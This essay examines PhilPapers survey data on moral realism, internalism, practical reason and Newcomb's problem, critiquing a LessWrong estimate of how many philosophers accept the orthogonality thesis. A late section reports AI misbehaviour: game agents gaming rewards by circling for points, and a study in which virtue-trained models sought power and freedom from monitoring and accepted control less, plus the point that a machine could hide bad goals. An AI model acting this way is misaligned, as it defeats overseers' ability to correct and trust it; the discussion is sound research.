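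The opinion leader model shows how badly the approximation can fail. Suppose philosophers are right 55% of the time and copy one leader 22% of the time, so that the correlation is again 0.05. The copied votes give the leader's side a large head start, so the total can be nearly even only if most of the people who judged for themselves chose the other side. Internalism's slight lead makes it likelier that the leader is an internalist, and so that most independent judges chose externalism. Because these judges far outnumber the leader, the credence in internalism is about 0.1%, compared with 52% from the approximation. The model fits the survey poorly, since it makes such an even split very unlikely, but the correlation figure alone doesn't rule it out.

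When a vote is this close, the credence depends much more on the assumptions than on the answers. If the counts had been reversed, with 562 respondents for internalism and 586 against, the 52% in the table would have been 48%. With the actual counts, lowering the correlation from 0.05 to 0 raises the 52% to over 99%. At a correlation of 0.05, a reader who started with a credence of 20% in internalism would end at 21%.

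A larger lead still provides more evidence after the correction. In 2020, 1,067 philosophers supported moral realism and 449 opposed it. A correlation of 0.05 reduces that lead of 618 to about eight votes. Starting from even odds, a lead of eight votes gives a credence of 83% if philosophers are right 55% of the time, but only 58% if they are right 51% of the time.

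## The estimate that two thirds of philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis

The LessWrong post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* tries to estimate that number from the 2009 survey. The survey did not ask about the thesis, which Bostrom did not name until 2012, so the post uses questions whose answers would imply a view on it.

### How the author reached 66%

The author coined the word "heterogonality" for the claim that enough intelligence would lead every possible agent to the same goals, and argued that the claim amounts to moral realism plus motivational internalism. This extends the motivating belief objection by reasoning that if all sufficiently intelligent agents discover the same moral truths and are moved by them, they will all have the same motivations.

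PhilPapers let respondents publish their answers under their names, and the author wrote a short program to collect them. The procedure had four steps:

1. Download the profile of every respondent who had made their answers public.
2. Read three answers from each profile: realism or anti-realism, cognitivism or non-cognitivism, and internalism or externalism. Accepting a view and leaning toward it counted the same.
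3. Discard anyone who gave an "other" answer to any of the three.
4. Count the people who chose realism, cognitivism and internalism as rejecting orthogonality, and everyone else who was left as accepting it.

The result was 66%. The author first gave it as 66.42512077294685%. A reader objected that the extra digits meant nothing, but they can be used to work out the sample size, which the author did not report. The 2009 survey had 3,226 respondents, and among fractions with denominators no larger than that, only those equal to 275/414 give these digits. So the program kept 414 people, or a multiple of 414, and counted 275 in every 414 as accepting orthogonality. If the 414 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way.

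### Who was in the sample

The sample was not random, because it included only people who chose to publish their answers. PhilPapers made publication optional because the questions were controversial within the profession, and other people might think less of respondents or treat them differently because of their answers. For example, a junior philosopher who hopes to be hired by a department full of moral realists has a reason to keep her anti-realism private. Nobody knows whether such choices raised or lowered the 66%.

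Some of the 414 may not have been professional philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers's *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* divides the 3,226 respondents into 931 faculty members from the 99 selected departments, 872 other philosophy faculty or PhDs, 829 graduate students, 217 undergraduates and 377 people who listed no affiliation. The last three groups make up 44% of respondents. The author's program did not check which group each person belonged to.

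Discarding the "other" answers removed many more people. Among the 931 faculty members, 35.3% gave an "other" answer on moral motivation, 17.3% on cognitivism and 15.9% on realism. The program would therefore discard at least 35% of that group, and over two thirds if few people gave more than one such answer. Many of those people did know the debate about motivation. According to PhilPeople's results page for that question, *Moral motivation*, 6.3% of the 931 accepted a combination of the two views, 6.0% were undecided and 4.8% found the question too unclear.

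The author discarded these people because their view on orthogonality was unknowable. That is true of a realist who is undecided about motivation, but not of an anti-realist who is. By the author's own definition, the anti-realist does not believe in heterogonality, whatever she decides about motivation. The same goes for an externalist who is undecided about realism. Discarding such people makes support for orthogonality look lower than it is.

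The choice of which respondents to discard could change the estimate by several percentage points. If the 931 faculty members' answers on realism and motivation were independent of each other, discarding everyone who answered "other" to either question would put support for orthogonality at 64%. Discarding only those whose position is actually unknown would put it at 71%.

The question about cognitivism further reduced the author's sample and should have added nothing. As the author points out, moral realists think that some moral claims are true, so a consistent realist also accepts that moral judgments can be true or false. The program discarded realist internalists who were unsure about cognitivism, and it would have counted any who chose non-cognitivism as accepting orthogonality.

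### Why the totals are not enough

Despite these faults, the author was right to look at each person's answers together, because the survey's totals show how many people are realists and how many are internalists, but not how many are both.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62% of respondents familiar with the issue favoured realism and 41% favoured internalism. Among philosophers who know both issues and divide in those proportions, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 3% to 41%. It is 41% if all the internalists are realists, and 3% if the 38% who are not realists are all internalists.

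In the survey, 62% of philosophers are realists and 41% are internalists. If the two answers are independent, about 25% hold both views. Leaving out the "other" answers raises realism to 70.4%, internalism to 51.0%, and the share holding both to 36%. The author counts the remaining 64% as accepting orthogonality, which is close to the 66% from the public profiles.

The answers are not independent. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists a correlation of 0.194 between moral realism and externalism among the 931 faculty members in 2009. The link is weak, but it means realists are less likely than anti-realists to be internalists, as Dung supposed. Cognitivism also correlates with externalism, at 0.174.

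If p is the share of realists, q the share of internalists and r the correlation between realism and externalism, then:

share holding both = p × q − r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With the 2020 shares and the 2009 correlation, this is 0.359 − 0.194 × 0.228, or about 0.315. The share holding both views falls from 36% to about 31%, and support for orthogonality rises from 64% to about 69%. These figures are approximate, partly because PhilPapers' correlations also depend on how firmly people hold their views.

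The 66% from the public profiles lies between these two figures, which is some reason to think that self-selection did not distort it badly. All three figures leave out the people who gave "other" answers, so the comparison provides no information about them.

### Ethicists' answers

Ethicists have probably thought about these questions more than most philosophers. Another LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, lists the answers of ethicists from the 100 departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey. Besides meta-ethicists, this group includes normative ethicists, who study which general principles make acts right or wrong, and applied ethicists, who study practical questions such as whether to eat meat.

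The last column of the table shows the share of philosophers who would accept orthogonality by the first author's definition, assuming independence and leaving out "other" answers. The other columns leave out only people who skipped the question or did not know the issue.

| Group (2020) | Realism / anti-realism (%) | Internalism / externalism (%) | Implied support for orthogonality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
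| All respondents | 62 / 26 | 41 / 39 | 64 |
| Comparable departments | 62 / 27 | 38 / 42 | 67 |
| Meta-ethicists there | 68 / 22 | 35 / 47 | 68 |
| Normative ethicists there | 74 / 16 | 34 / 51 | 67 |
| Applied ethicists there | 67 / 23 | 53 / 37 | 56 |

The estimated support for orthogonality is almost the same among meta-ethicists as among their colleagues in the same departments. Meta-ethicists are somewhat more likely to be realists, which lowers the estimate, and somewhat less likely to be internalists, which raises it. Normative ethicists differ more from their colleagues on both questions, but the differences again cancel out. Only applied ethicists have a noticeably lower estimate, because most of them are internalists.

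The groups are small. Of the 94 meta-ethicists who answered on realism, 92 also knew the debate about motivation, and only about 75 of them took a side. Chance alone could move the 68% figure by about nine points either way. Only 57 applied ethicists answered on motivation.

The survey's organisers also compared specialists with other philosophers across all the 2020 respondents, and listed the differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The list includes cognitivism but not realism or moral motivation. Among those who chose a side, 83.0% of meta-ethicists and 76.8% of other philosophers supported cognitivism.

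### Who counts as accepting orthogonality

Even an exact count of philosophers who are both realists and internalists would not show how many accept the orthogonality thesis. The author treated heterogonality as the negation of orthogonality, but a person can reject both. A philosopher might think that a superintelligent being could devote itself to music, mathematics or conquest, but could never care only about counting grains of sand. She would deny both that high intelligence can go with almost any goal and that it leads everyone to the same goals. If she were an anti-realist, the author's method would count her as accepting orthogonality.

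One reader of the post proposed calling the claim that intelligence leads to one set of goals "inevitability" and its denial "weak orthogonality". In those terms, the 66% is an estimate of support for weak orthogonality. The argument for AI risk depends on a slightly different claim, that at least some of the goals a very intelligent machine could have are bad.

Another reader thought 66% was too high and gave the philosopher Nick Land as an example of someone the method would misclassify. Land does not appear to be a moral realist and internalist, yet he rejects orthogonality. He thinks the only real purposes are those that serve almost any goal, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. On that view, all intelligent agents end up wanting the same things, but those things have nothing to do with being good. Land therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis but accepts the premise it is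 meant to support, that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

A third reader argued that philosophers' views need not be consistent. Someone can believe that lying is always wrong, know that praising a bad dinner is lying, and still think it is fine to praise the dinner. Similarly, a philosopher could accept realism, internalism and orthogonality without noticing any conflict. This reader added that many respondents were probably thinking only of humans when they answered the question about motivation.

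The author accepted these objections as correct and important, and replied that the true figure might be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The author still defended equating heterogonality with realism plus internalism, arguing that most people who expect all intelligent agents to share one set of goals would regard those goals as morality. Land is an exception, and nobody has counted how many others there are.

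The author did not explain where the range of 50% to 80% came from, but it is almost the same as the range that the 2020 totals allow. Among philosophers who take a side on both questions, between 21% and 51% could accept both internalism and realism, which leaves between 49% and 79% for orthogonality. But that range covers only the uncertainty about how many philosophers hold both views, whereas the readers were questioning what those views imply. If Dung is right that even internalism and realism together do not make capable machines moral, philosophers who hold both can consistently accept orthogonality too, and the true figure could be well above 80%.

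## What moral realism and internalism imply about machines

The LessWrong estimate counted philosophers who accept both moral realism and motivational internalism as rejecting orthogonality. This assumes that if both views are true, any sufficiently intelligent machine will discover what is right and do it. The two views alone do not imply this, since both could be true in a world where very capable machines behave badly.

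### A machine that steals

Suppose a very capable machine repairs lifts, and its main goal is to finish every repair on time. One night it needs a part that no supplier can deliver before morning, and it sees one in a stranger's unlocked van. It judges that taking the part would be theft and that theft is wrong. This judgment slightly motivates it to leave the part alone, but its motivation to finish the repair is ten times as strong, so it takes the part.

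Even if theft is objectively wrong, this story is consistent with both realism and internalism. For the two views to guarantee good behaviour, four more things would have to be true:

1. The machine can discover the moral truth.
2. The machine makes moral judgments.
3. Internalism applies to every possible agent, including machines.
4. The moral motivation outweighs the machine's other goals.

In the story, only the fourth is false. With small changes, any of the others could be false instead, and the van's owner would still lose the part.

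Even if moral facts exist, a machine may be unable to discover them, just as no amount of intelligence will recover what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. *Against Coercion* (2026), however, gives humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing on moral values if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. But it also stresses that agents can break moral rules, unlike physical laws, so even a machine that knows the rules may not follow them.

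The second fails if the machine predicts that the owner will be angry and may call the police, but never classifies the act as right or wrong. Bostrom suggests that an intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes three tests for whether a machine has an ethics of its own: it must work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models fail all three. Because the second test requires the intention to do right, a machine that reasoned well about ethics but ignored its conclusions would fail it too.

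The fourth is the least likely to follow from internalism, which most philosophers understand as a claim about having some motivation, not about its strength. Bostrom points out that a strong enough standing desire could override any belief that motivates by itself. Still, a slight motivation can affect what a machine does. The lift machine would find the owner and buy the part if doing so delayed it by only a few minutes, and a machine that cared slightly about people might leave them alone if harming them would gain it little. But the argument for AI risk assumes that a machine could gain a great deal by taking power from people.

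Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for three claims together: moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He calls the second claim cognitivism, but in the surveys that word meant only that moral judgments express beliefs. Someone could accept that and still think nobody knows which moral beliefs are true. The third claim is also much stronger than the internalism philosophers usually debate, which is compatible with people doing things they sincerely think are wrong.

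Even if the whole package is true, machines will spare humanity only if morality requires it. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A perfectly moral machine would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Few philosophers seem to accept hedonistic utilitarianism. In the 2020 survey, only 12.7% of those familiar with the question favoured hedonism or a similar theory of well-being, and not all of them are utilitarians. Dung replies that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. But an estimate of humanity's chance of survival still has to include this possibility.

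The four extra conditions matter a great deal to anyone who uses survey shares as weights. Multiplying the shares of metaethicists who favour realism and internalism gave a credence of 0.27 that both are true. The surveys did not cover any of the four conditions, so this example uses an invented credence of 0.5 for each, given the ones before it. The chance that capable machines turn out moral by this route is then 0.27 × 0.5⁴, or just under 2%.

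### The amoralist

The third condition, that internalism applies to machines, raises an old debate about the amoralist, a person who judges an act wrong and does not care. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. He also imagines professors of moral philosophy who understand morality very well but are not motivated to behave morally.

The philosopher David Brink used the amoralist to argue for externalism. He thought that such a person is clearly conceivable, and that internalists define the problem away instead of answering it. Many internalists reply that the amoralist does not really make moral judgments. R. M. Hare thought that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that when they call theft wrong they mean only that others call it wrong. Other internalists think the amoralist has not fully mastered the word "wrong".

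If Hare is right, a lift machine with no motivation to leave the part alone has not sincerely judged that theft is wrong. The machine has still stolen the part, which is why Dung holds that even the strongest internalism does not make machines safe.

Some internalists make a weaker claim. Michael Smith held that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Others restrict internalism to psychologically normal people, which would exclude most machines. Smith's version could apply to machines, but it would imply only that the lift machine is irrational.

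Irrationality of this kind need not make a machine less capable. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at making plans, such as scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

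Externalists have to explain why moral judgments so often do motivate people. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that many people want to be moral. Smith objected that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, and that caring about them only because they are right would be a kind of fetish. Whoever is right about people, engineers could try to give a machine either kind of motivation. So machines could be moral or immoral whether externalism or internalism is true.

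### Would an intelligent machine reconsider its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) raise doubts about machine motives without first settling the debate over internalism. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons. A superintelligent machine is supposed to surpass people in nearly every kind of thinking, so Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't do the same.

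Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Writers on AI risk expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They argue that a machine that can reason about things outside the game, such as its power supply, should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it.

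They compare narrow intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who must keep working out which goals matter. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But this example partly undermines their point, because the general changes her plans to serve a larger goal that she has not questioned.

Häggström agrees that the machine could consider whether some things are more important than winning, but doubts it would conclude that they are. Greater intelligence makes a thinker less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "more useful for winning at Go", it is false that anything is more important than winning.

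A machine needs a standard to compare two goals, and Häggström thinks it will use the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will switch to nature conservation only if switching would produce more paperclips. Usually it would not, so the machine keeps its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the machine adopts conservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine then changes its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

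Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular. It assumes that a very intelligent machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. The reasoning does show that the ability to reflect on goals is not enough, because something also has to make the machine prefer the moral goal when it reflects.

Real machines may not have goals as definite as the paperclip maximiser's. Bostrom suggests that people let their goals drift partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are. If training leaves a machine with muddled, partly conflicting tendencies, reflection might change its goals a great deal, though this argument doesn't show that the change would be for the better.

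### Rejecting orthogonality without moral realism

There are reasons besides realism and internalism to doubt that intelligence can go with any goal. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong distinguishes two ways orthogonality could fail for the superintelligent machines that people might build. There could be large categories of goals that no such machine could have ("incompleteness"), or all such machines could have one of a small set of goals ("convergence").

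Suppose there are 1,000 possible final goals. If a highly intelligent agent cannot have 400 of them, the orthogonality thesis is false, but 600 remain, and many of those may be terrible. Heterogonality, an extreme form of convergence, excludes 999. Even then, machines would not be moral unless the one remaining goal is good.

Häggström describes possibilities in between. As a machine becomes more intelligent and revises its goals, those goals might settle at one of several stable points, some good and some bad. Engineers could not freely choose the goals it ends up with, but they could try to start it near one of the good points.

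Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely. Anyone who builds a superintelligence for some purpose has a reason to stop it from acquiring a different purpose, and if convergence is true, nearly all such efforts must fail, even when the builders know about the danger. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately predicts the results of any action. Engineers could connect it to a simpler machine with almost any goal, which would query the oracle about each option and choose the one that best served its goal. Together the two would form a superintelligence with that goal.

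This argument works only if engineers can separate the ability to predict from the goals that guide it. Railton suggests that minds learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together, which is one reason to doubt that engineers can separate the two. Armstrong himself says his case against incompleteness is weaker than his case against convergence.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality on biological grounds. It argues that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence completely from values, whereas in living things perception, learning and reasoning evolved to support good decisions. But "good" here means good for the organism, so a cuckoo chick makes a good decision when it pushes the other eggs out of the nest. An evolutionary link between intelligence and values might rule out a machine that only counts sand and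 still allow one that is ruthless in protecting itself.

Nick Land's view is similar in this respect. He thinks intelligent agents end up pursuing only things like survival and resources. If he is right, machines would be more dangerous than if orthogonality were true, because even careful engineers could not give them any other final goal.

Some followers of Immanuel Kant, called constitutivists, offer a more reassuring kind of convergence by deriving moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. In outline, he reasoned that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and some well-being, and so must claim a right to them. To be consistent, the agent must then grant the same right to everyone else who acts for a purpose. If the argument works, it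 applies to machines as well as people.

Critics often object to the step from needing something to having a right to it. The lift machine needs electricity, but it can recognise this without thinking that anyone has a duty to supply it. A constitutivist might answer that a machine which claims no such right is not fully an agent. Even if that is so, the machine could still repair lifts, make plans and steal.

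An Oxford University Press blog post (2015) raises a related objection, that Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine could be extremely good at achieving its objectives without being such an agent.

Kantian views point to another problem with the estimate that two thirds of philosophers accept orthogonality. Many constitutivists are constructivists, who think that moral truths depend in some way on the standpoint of agents, and some of them deny moral realism. In 2020, 20.8% of respondents familiar with the relevant question favoured constructivism. An anti-realist who found Gewirth's argument convincing would reject orthogonality, but the estimate's method would count her as accepting it.

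### Which version of orthogonality the argument needs

The word "orthogonality" covers at least three different claims.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | For almost any goal, some possible agent combines it with high intelligence. | Proof that high intelligence excludes large categories of goals |
| Strong | Apart from the difficulty of the goal itself, no goal makes an intelligent agent harder to build. | Goals that intelligent agents can have only through awkward or inefficient designs |
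| Practical | The methods people actually use could well produce very capable machines with bad goals, and intelligence would not correct those goals. | Evidence that these methods reliably produce good goals in very capable machines |

Bostrom's thesis is the weak version, and he says that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. (The LessWrong reader who spoke of "weak orthogonality" meant something weaker still, that intelligence does not lead every agent to the same goals.) Armstrong also defends a claim closer to the practical version, that high intelligence constrains the goals of machines people could build very little. He says his arguments make this more likely but do not prove it.

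The argument for AI risk depends on the practical version. If a sand-counting superintelligence is possible but every method anyone would use produces kind machines, the weak version is true and there is little to fear. The danger is real if common methods often produce machines that seek power, even if nobody could build a sand-counter and the weak version may be false.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of confusing these claims. According to the essay, they defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible in theory, then rely on a stronger one that makes hostile AI seem more likely than the evidence justifies. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Bostrom's thesis as evidence of what developers will probably build. Even Tarsney's more cautious version does not address how often training will go wrong.

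The distinction also affects how much moral realism and internalism matter. *The domain of orthogonality*, another online essay, argues against Bostrom that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. That may be right if high intelligence brings knowledge of those truths. But the argument might exclude only machines that understand morality in the way that motivates people. The practical version would still hold if common methods can produce very capable machines without that understanding.

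### The question about practical reason

The 2020 survey included a question on whether respondents favoured an Aristotelian, Humean or Kantian view of practical reason, the reasoning that guides action. This question is closer to the dispute about orthogonality than the questions on realism and internalism are. Like the other questions, it gave no definitions.

On a typical Humean view, reason helps people get what they want but does not determine what they should ultimately want. Kantians think that reason itself imposes requirements, including moral ones, on everyone who can reason. Aristotelians usually connect practical reason with living well, and many think that what counts as living well depends on the kind of creature one is.

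| View of practical reason (2020) | Respondents | Share of those familiar with the issue (%) | Share who favoured only this view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 344 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| Humean | 272 | 30.6 | 28.3 |
| Kantian | 168 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| Other | 143 | 16.1 | |

This question is more relevant because it is about how reasoning can change an agent's goals. If Humeans are right, a machine could reason perfectly and never find a reason to give up an arbitrary goal, unless another of its goals conflicted with it. If Kantians are right, at least one kind of reasoning leads away from such goals. Philosophers can answer either way without being realists, so using this question also counts the anti-realist Kantians whom the LessWrong method misclassifies.

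Philosophers outside the 30.6% who are Humeans could also accept orthogonality. A Kantian could agree with Bostrom that a machine might be superb at planning but lack the part of reason that makes people moral. She would think the machine intelligent but not fully rational, and could be as worried about it as a Humean.

Aristotelians, the largest group, are the hardest to classify. If living well depends on one's kind, a machine might have a good of its own that has little to do with human welfare, or no good at all. But an Aristotelian could also think that real practical wisdom includes justice towards others, whatever kind of creature has it. If only Kantians reject orthogonality, 18.9% of these respondents reject it. If every Aristotelian rejects it too, the figure could be as high as 57.6%, or slightly lower because some people chose both views. This range reflects real uncertainty about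 what the answers imply, but it is too wide to provide a useful weight.

Fewer philosophers answered this question than the one about realism. It was one of the 60 additional questions, and about 890 respondents were familiar enough with the issue to count in the results.

### What existing AI systems show

The practical version of orthogonality is partly an empirical claim, so the behaviour of real AI systems is relevant to it. Dung points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results and not others. Engineers can train systems to do well on many different rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to keep moving in circles to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. Training made them better at earning the reward, but it did not lead them to evaluate whether the reward was worth earning.

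These systems had narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether every kind of reward could produce a machine that is good at a wide range of real tasks. If only some kinds can, that would limit the goals of capable machines. He also notes that it is less clear what goals, if any, a system has when engineers train it in other ways.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested whether language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, make ethical decisions in situations based on science fiction. According to the paper, the model it tested understood ethics and human intentions well, and this appears to challenge the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about goals, though, and a machine can know what people consider ethical without caring about it. The results are still some evidence about the model's motives, since giving advice is one of the main things a language model does, but they are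 weaker evidence of what it would do when acting on its own.

Moral understanding could also make a machine less likely to cause an accident by taking a badly worded goal literally, as in the paperclip story. Thorstad cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit such mistakes. Current models can recognize that a person who asks for more paperclips does not want to be turned into paperclips, but this helps only if the models also aim to do what the person meant.

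Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, tested how moral training affects a model's other aims. They wrote three constitutions, or sets of principles. The first described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, who pursues excellence and has dignity and autonomy. The second described a subordinate agent, who accepts human authority, and the third described a generally helpful and harmless assistant. For each constitution, a language model criticised draft answers and revised them to fit the principles, and the researchers trained models on the revised answers.

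They then tested ordinary safety, such as whether a model would help with weapons, cybercrime or harassment. They also tested for attitudes and behaviour that could threaten humanity in a much more powerful system, such as wanting more power and wealth or wanting to be free of constant monitoring. The researchers looked at what the models said and at what they did in simulated tasks.

Models trained on the virtue constitution did especially well on ordinary safety. But the more of this training they received, the more they showed attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a powerful system. The subordinate models showed these the least, but did worst on ordinary safety because people could more easily use them to do harm.

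The result gives limited support to the practical version of orthogonality. The researchers gave the same starting model quite different aims by changing the principles used in training, and the model's intelligence did not make those aims converge. But all three constitutions contained broadly reasonable principles, so the experiment does not show that engineers could give a capable model almost any goal, such as counting sand.

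The experiment also suggests that a moral machine may not be safe, although the choice of moral theory explains part of this. The virtue constitution called for autonomy and self-worth, so models trained on it were unsurprisingly less willing to accept control. Principles that gave more weight to humility, or to the danger of being wrong, might have had a different effect. The experiment therefore does not show that a machine would resist people if it discovered the true morality.

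This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that much more intelligent machines would converge on good goals, because Del Pinal and colleagues mainly compared sets of principles, not levels of intelligence. A more direct test would be to train models of increasing ability towards a bad goal, using the same training for each. If intelligence leads to morality, the training should work less well on more capable models.

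Even that result would be hard to interpret. A more capable model might resist the training because it had come to care about morality, or because it was protecting whatever goals it already had, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser would. Or it might only appear to resist or comply. Thorstad points out that researchers still struggle to understand what goes on inside current systems, and that a machine with bad goals could have a reason to hide them.

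## Newcomb's problem and the gap between decision theorists and AI risk writers

Moral realism and internalism bear on what goals a machine might have, while Newcomb's problem is about how an agent should choose given its goals. Most academic decision theorists would take both boxes, but a large majority on LessWrong, where people worried about AI risk have argued about the problem for years, would take only one.

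### One box or two

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if a predictor expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a predictor who has been right 99% of the time.

An evidential decision theorist works out how much money she should expect, given each choice:

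- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing comes out ahead by $979,000.

A causal decision theorist replies that her choice cannot change what is in the boxes. If p is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise her to take both.

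With these amounts, the two theories disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because evidential theory then recommends taking only one box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could stage such a game today, using statistical patterns in people's histories and in the results of a short examination. He thinks that picturing the game this concretely makes it clear that we should take both boxes.

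He gives a different answer for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He sees no way for a predictor to be that accurate except by simulating the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is true, the simulated person is conscious too, and a woman looking at the boxes cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and wants the real participant to be rich either way, then even by causal reasoning, one-boxing gains an average of $500,000 and costs an average of $500.

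The survey question did not mention a predictor, so two philosophers with the same theory could have answered it differently because they imagined different predictors.

### Functional decision theory

Many one-boxers on LessWrong are not evidential decision theorists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a third view, functional decision theory. On this view, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results, wherever that function is computed.

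Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will display 7336, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the woman is like the second calculator. So when she considers taking one box, she should imagine that the predictor's model of her also takes one box, in which case the million is there.

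The smoking lesion problem separates functional decision theory from evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On simple versions of evidential theory, you should not smoke, because deciding to smoke would be evidence that you have the lesion. Causal theorists find this silly, since refusing a cigarette cannot remove a lesion. Functional theorists would also smoke, because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, but they take one box in Newcomb's problem.

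Causal theorists usually reply to the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone can invent a game that does so. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a predictor who pays only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would start choosing alphabetically because of it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a game pays people for how they reason, while Newcomb's predictor pays them only for what they choose, and anyone can choose one box.

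The version in which both boxes are transparent is a harder case for them. According to a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, one contributor, Greene, proposes judging decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable. Applied to people's dispositions to choose, this approach recommends taking one box even when both are transparent, as does functional decision theory. The woman can see $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other, and she is supposed to leave the $1,000. Defenders point out that people disposed to do this usually find the million there. To a critic, that explains why it is good to be such a person, but not why she should leave the money now that she can see it.

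It is also hard to say when two systems compute the same function. Suppose people in sandals nearly always take one box, and a predictor gets 99% of her predictions right by looking at shoes. She has no model of anyone's reasoning, so her predictions seem more like the lesion than the second calculator, and a functional theorist should apparently take both boxes, even though the money and the accuracy are the same as before. The realistic predictors Neal describes also rely on statistical patterns, so functional theorists might have to agree with him about at least some of them.

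### The size of the gap

The table shows how different groups answered. Its last column leaves out everyone who did not choose a side, which makes the surveys easier to compare.

| Group | Number | One box (%) | Two boxes (%) | Two-boxers among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4 | 16.1 | 47 |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3 | 31.4 | 60 |
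| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8 | 61.3 | 70 |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2 | 39.0 | 56 |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21 | 73 | 78 |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4 | 6.6 | 10 |

In 2009, 19 decision theorists chose two boxes and 8 chose one. If they had answered like other faculty, about 16 of the 27 would have chosen two boxes, so the extra three could easily be chance. The 2020 result is stronger evidence that specialists differ. About 35 decision theorists chose two boxes and 10 chose one, whereas at the rates for all philosophers the split would have been 25 to 20. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

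The LessWrong figures are from 2012 and describe the forum's readers, many of whom do not write about AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to what AI risk writers think now.

### Shulman's puzzle

In 2013 Shulman, the one-boxer who wondered whether he should defer to philosophers, pointed out that undergraduates split about evenly, faculty lean toward two boxes, and specialists lean further. The 2009 decision theorists were also more likely than other faculty to be atheists and physicalists, as LessWrong readers tend to be. So LessWrong readers disagreed about the boxes with experts they usually agreed with. Most theists with an opinion, by contrast, were one-boxers.

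Shulman considered whether LessWrong readers were hedging. With $1 million at stake against $1,000, someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably right might still take one box in case it is wrong. But in a poll he ran on the forum, 77% of respondents were at least 80% confident in one-boxing, and most were at least 99% confident. He called this a weak test, but it suggests that few of them were hedging.

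Readers may also have heard mostly one side, since almost every post about decision theory on the forum had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Shulman thought opinion there might shift if academic decision theorists came to make their case.

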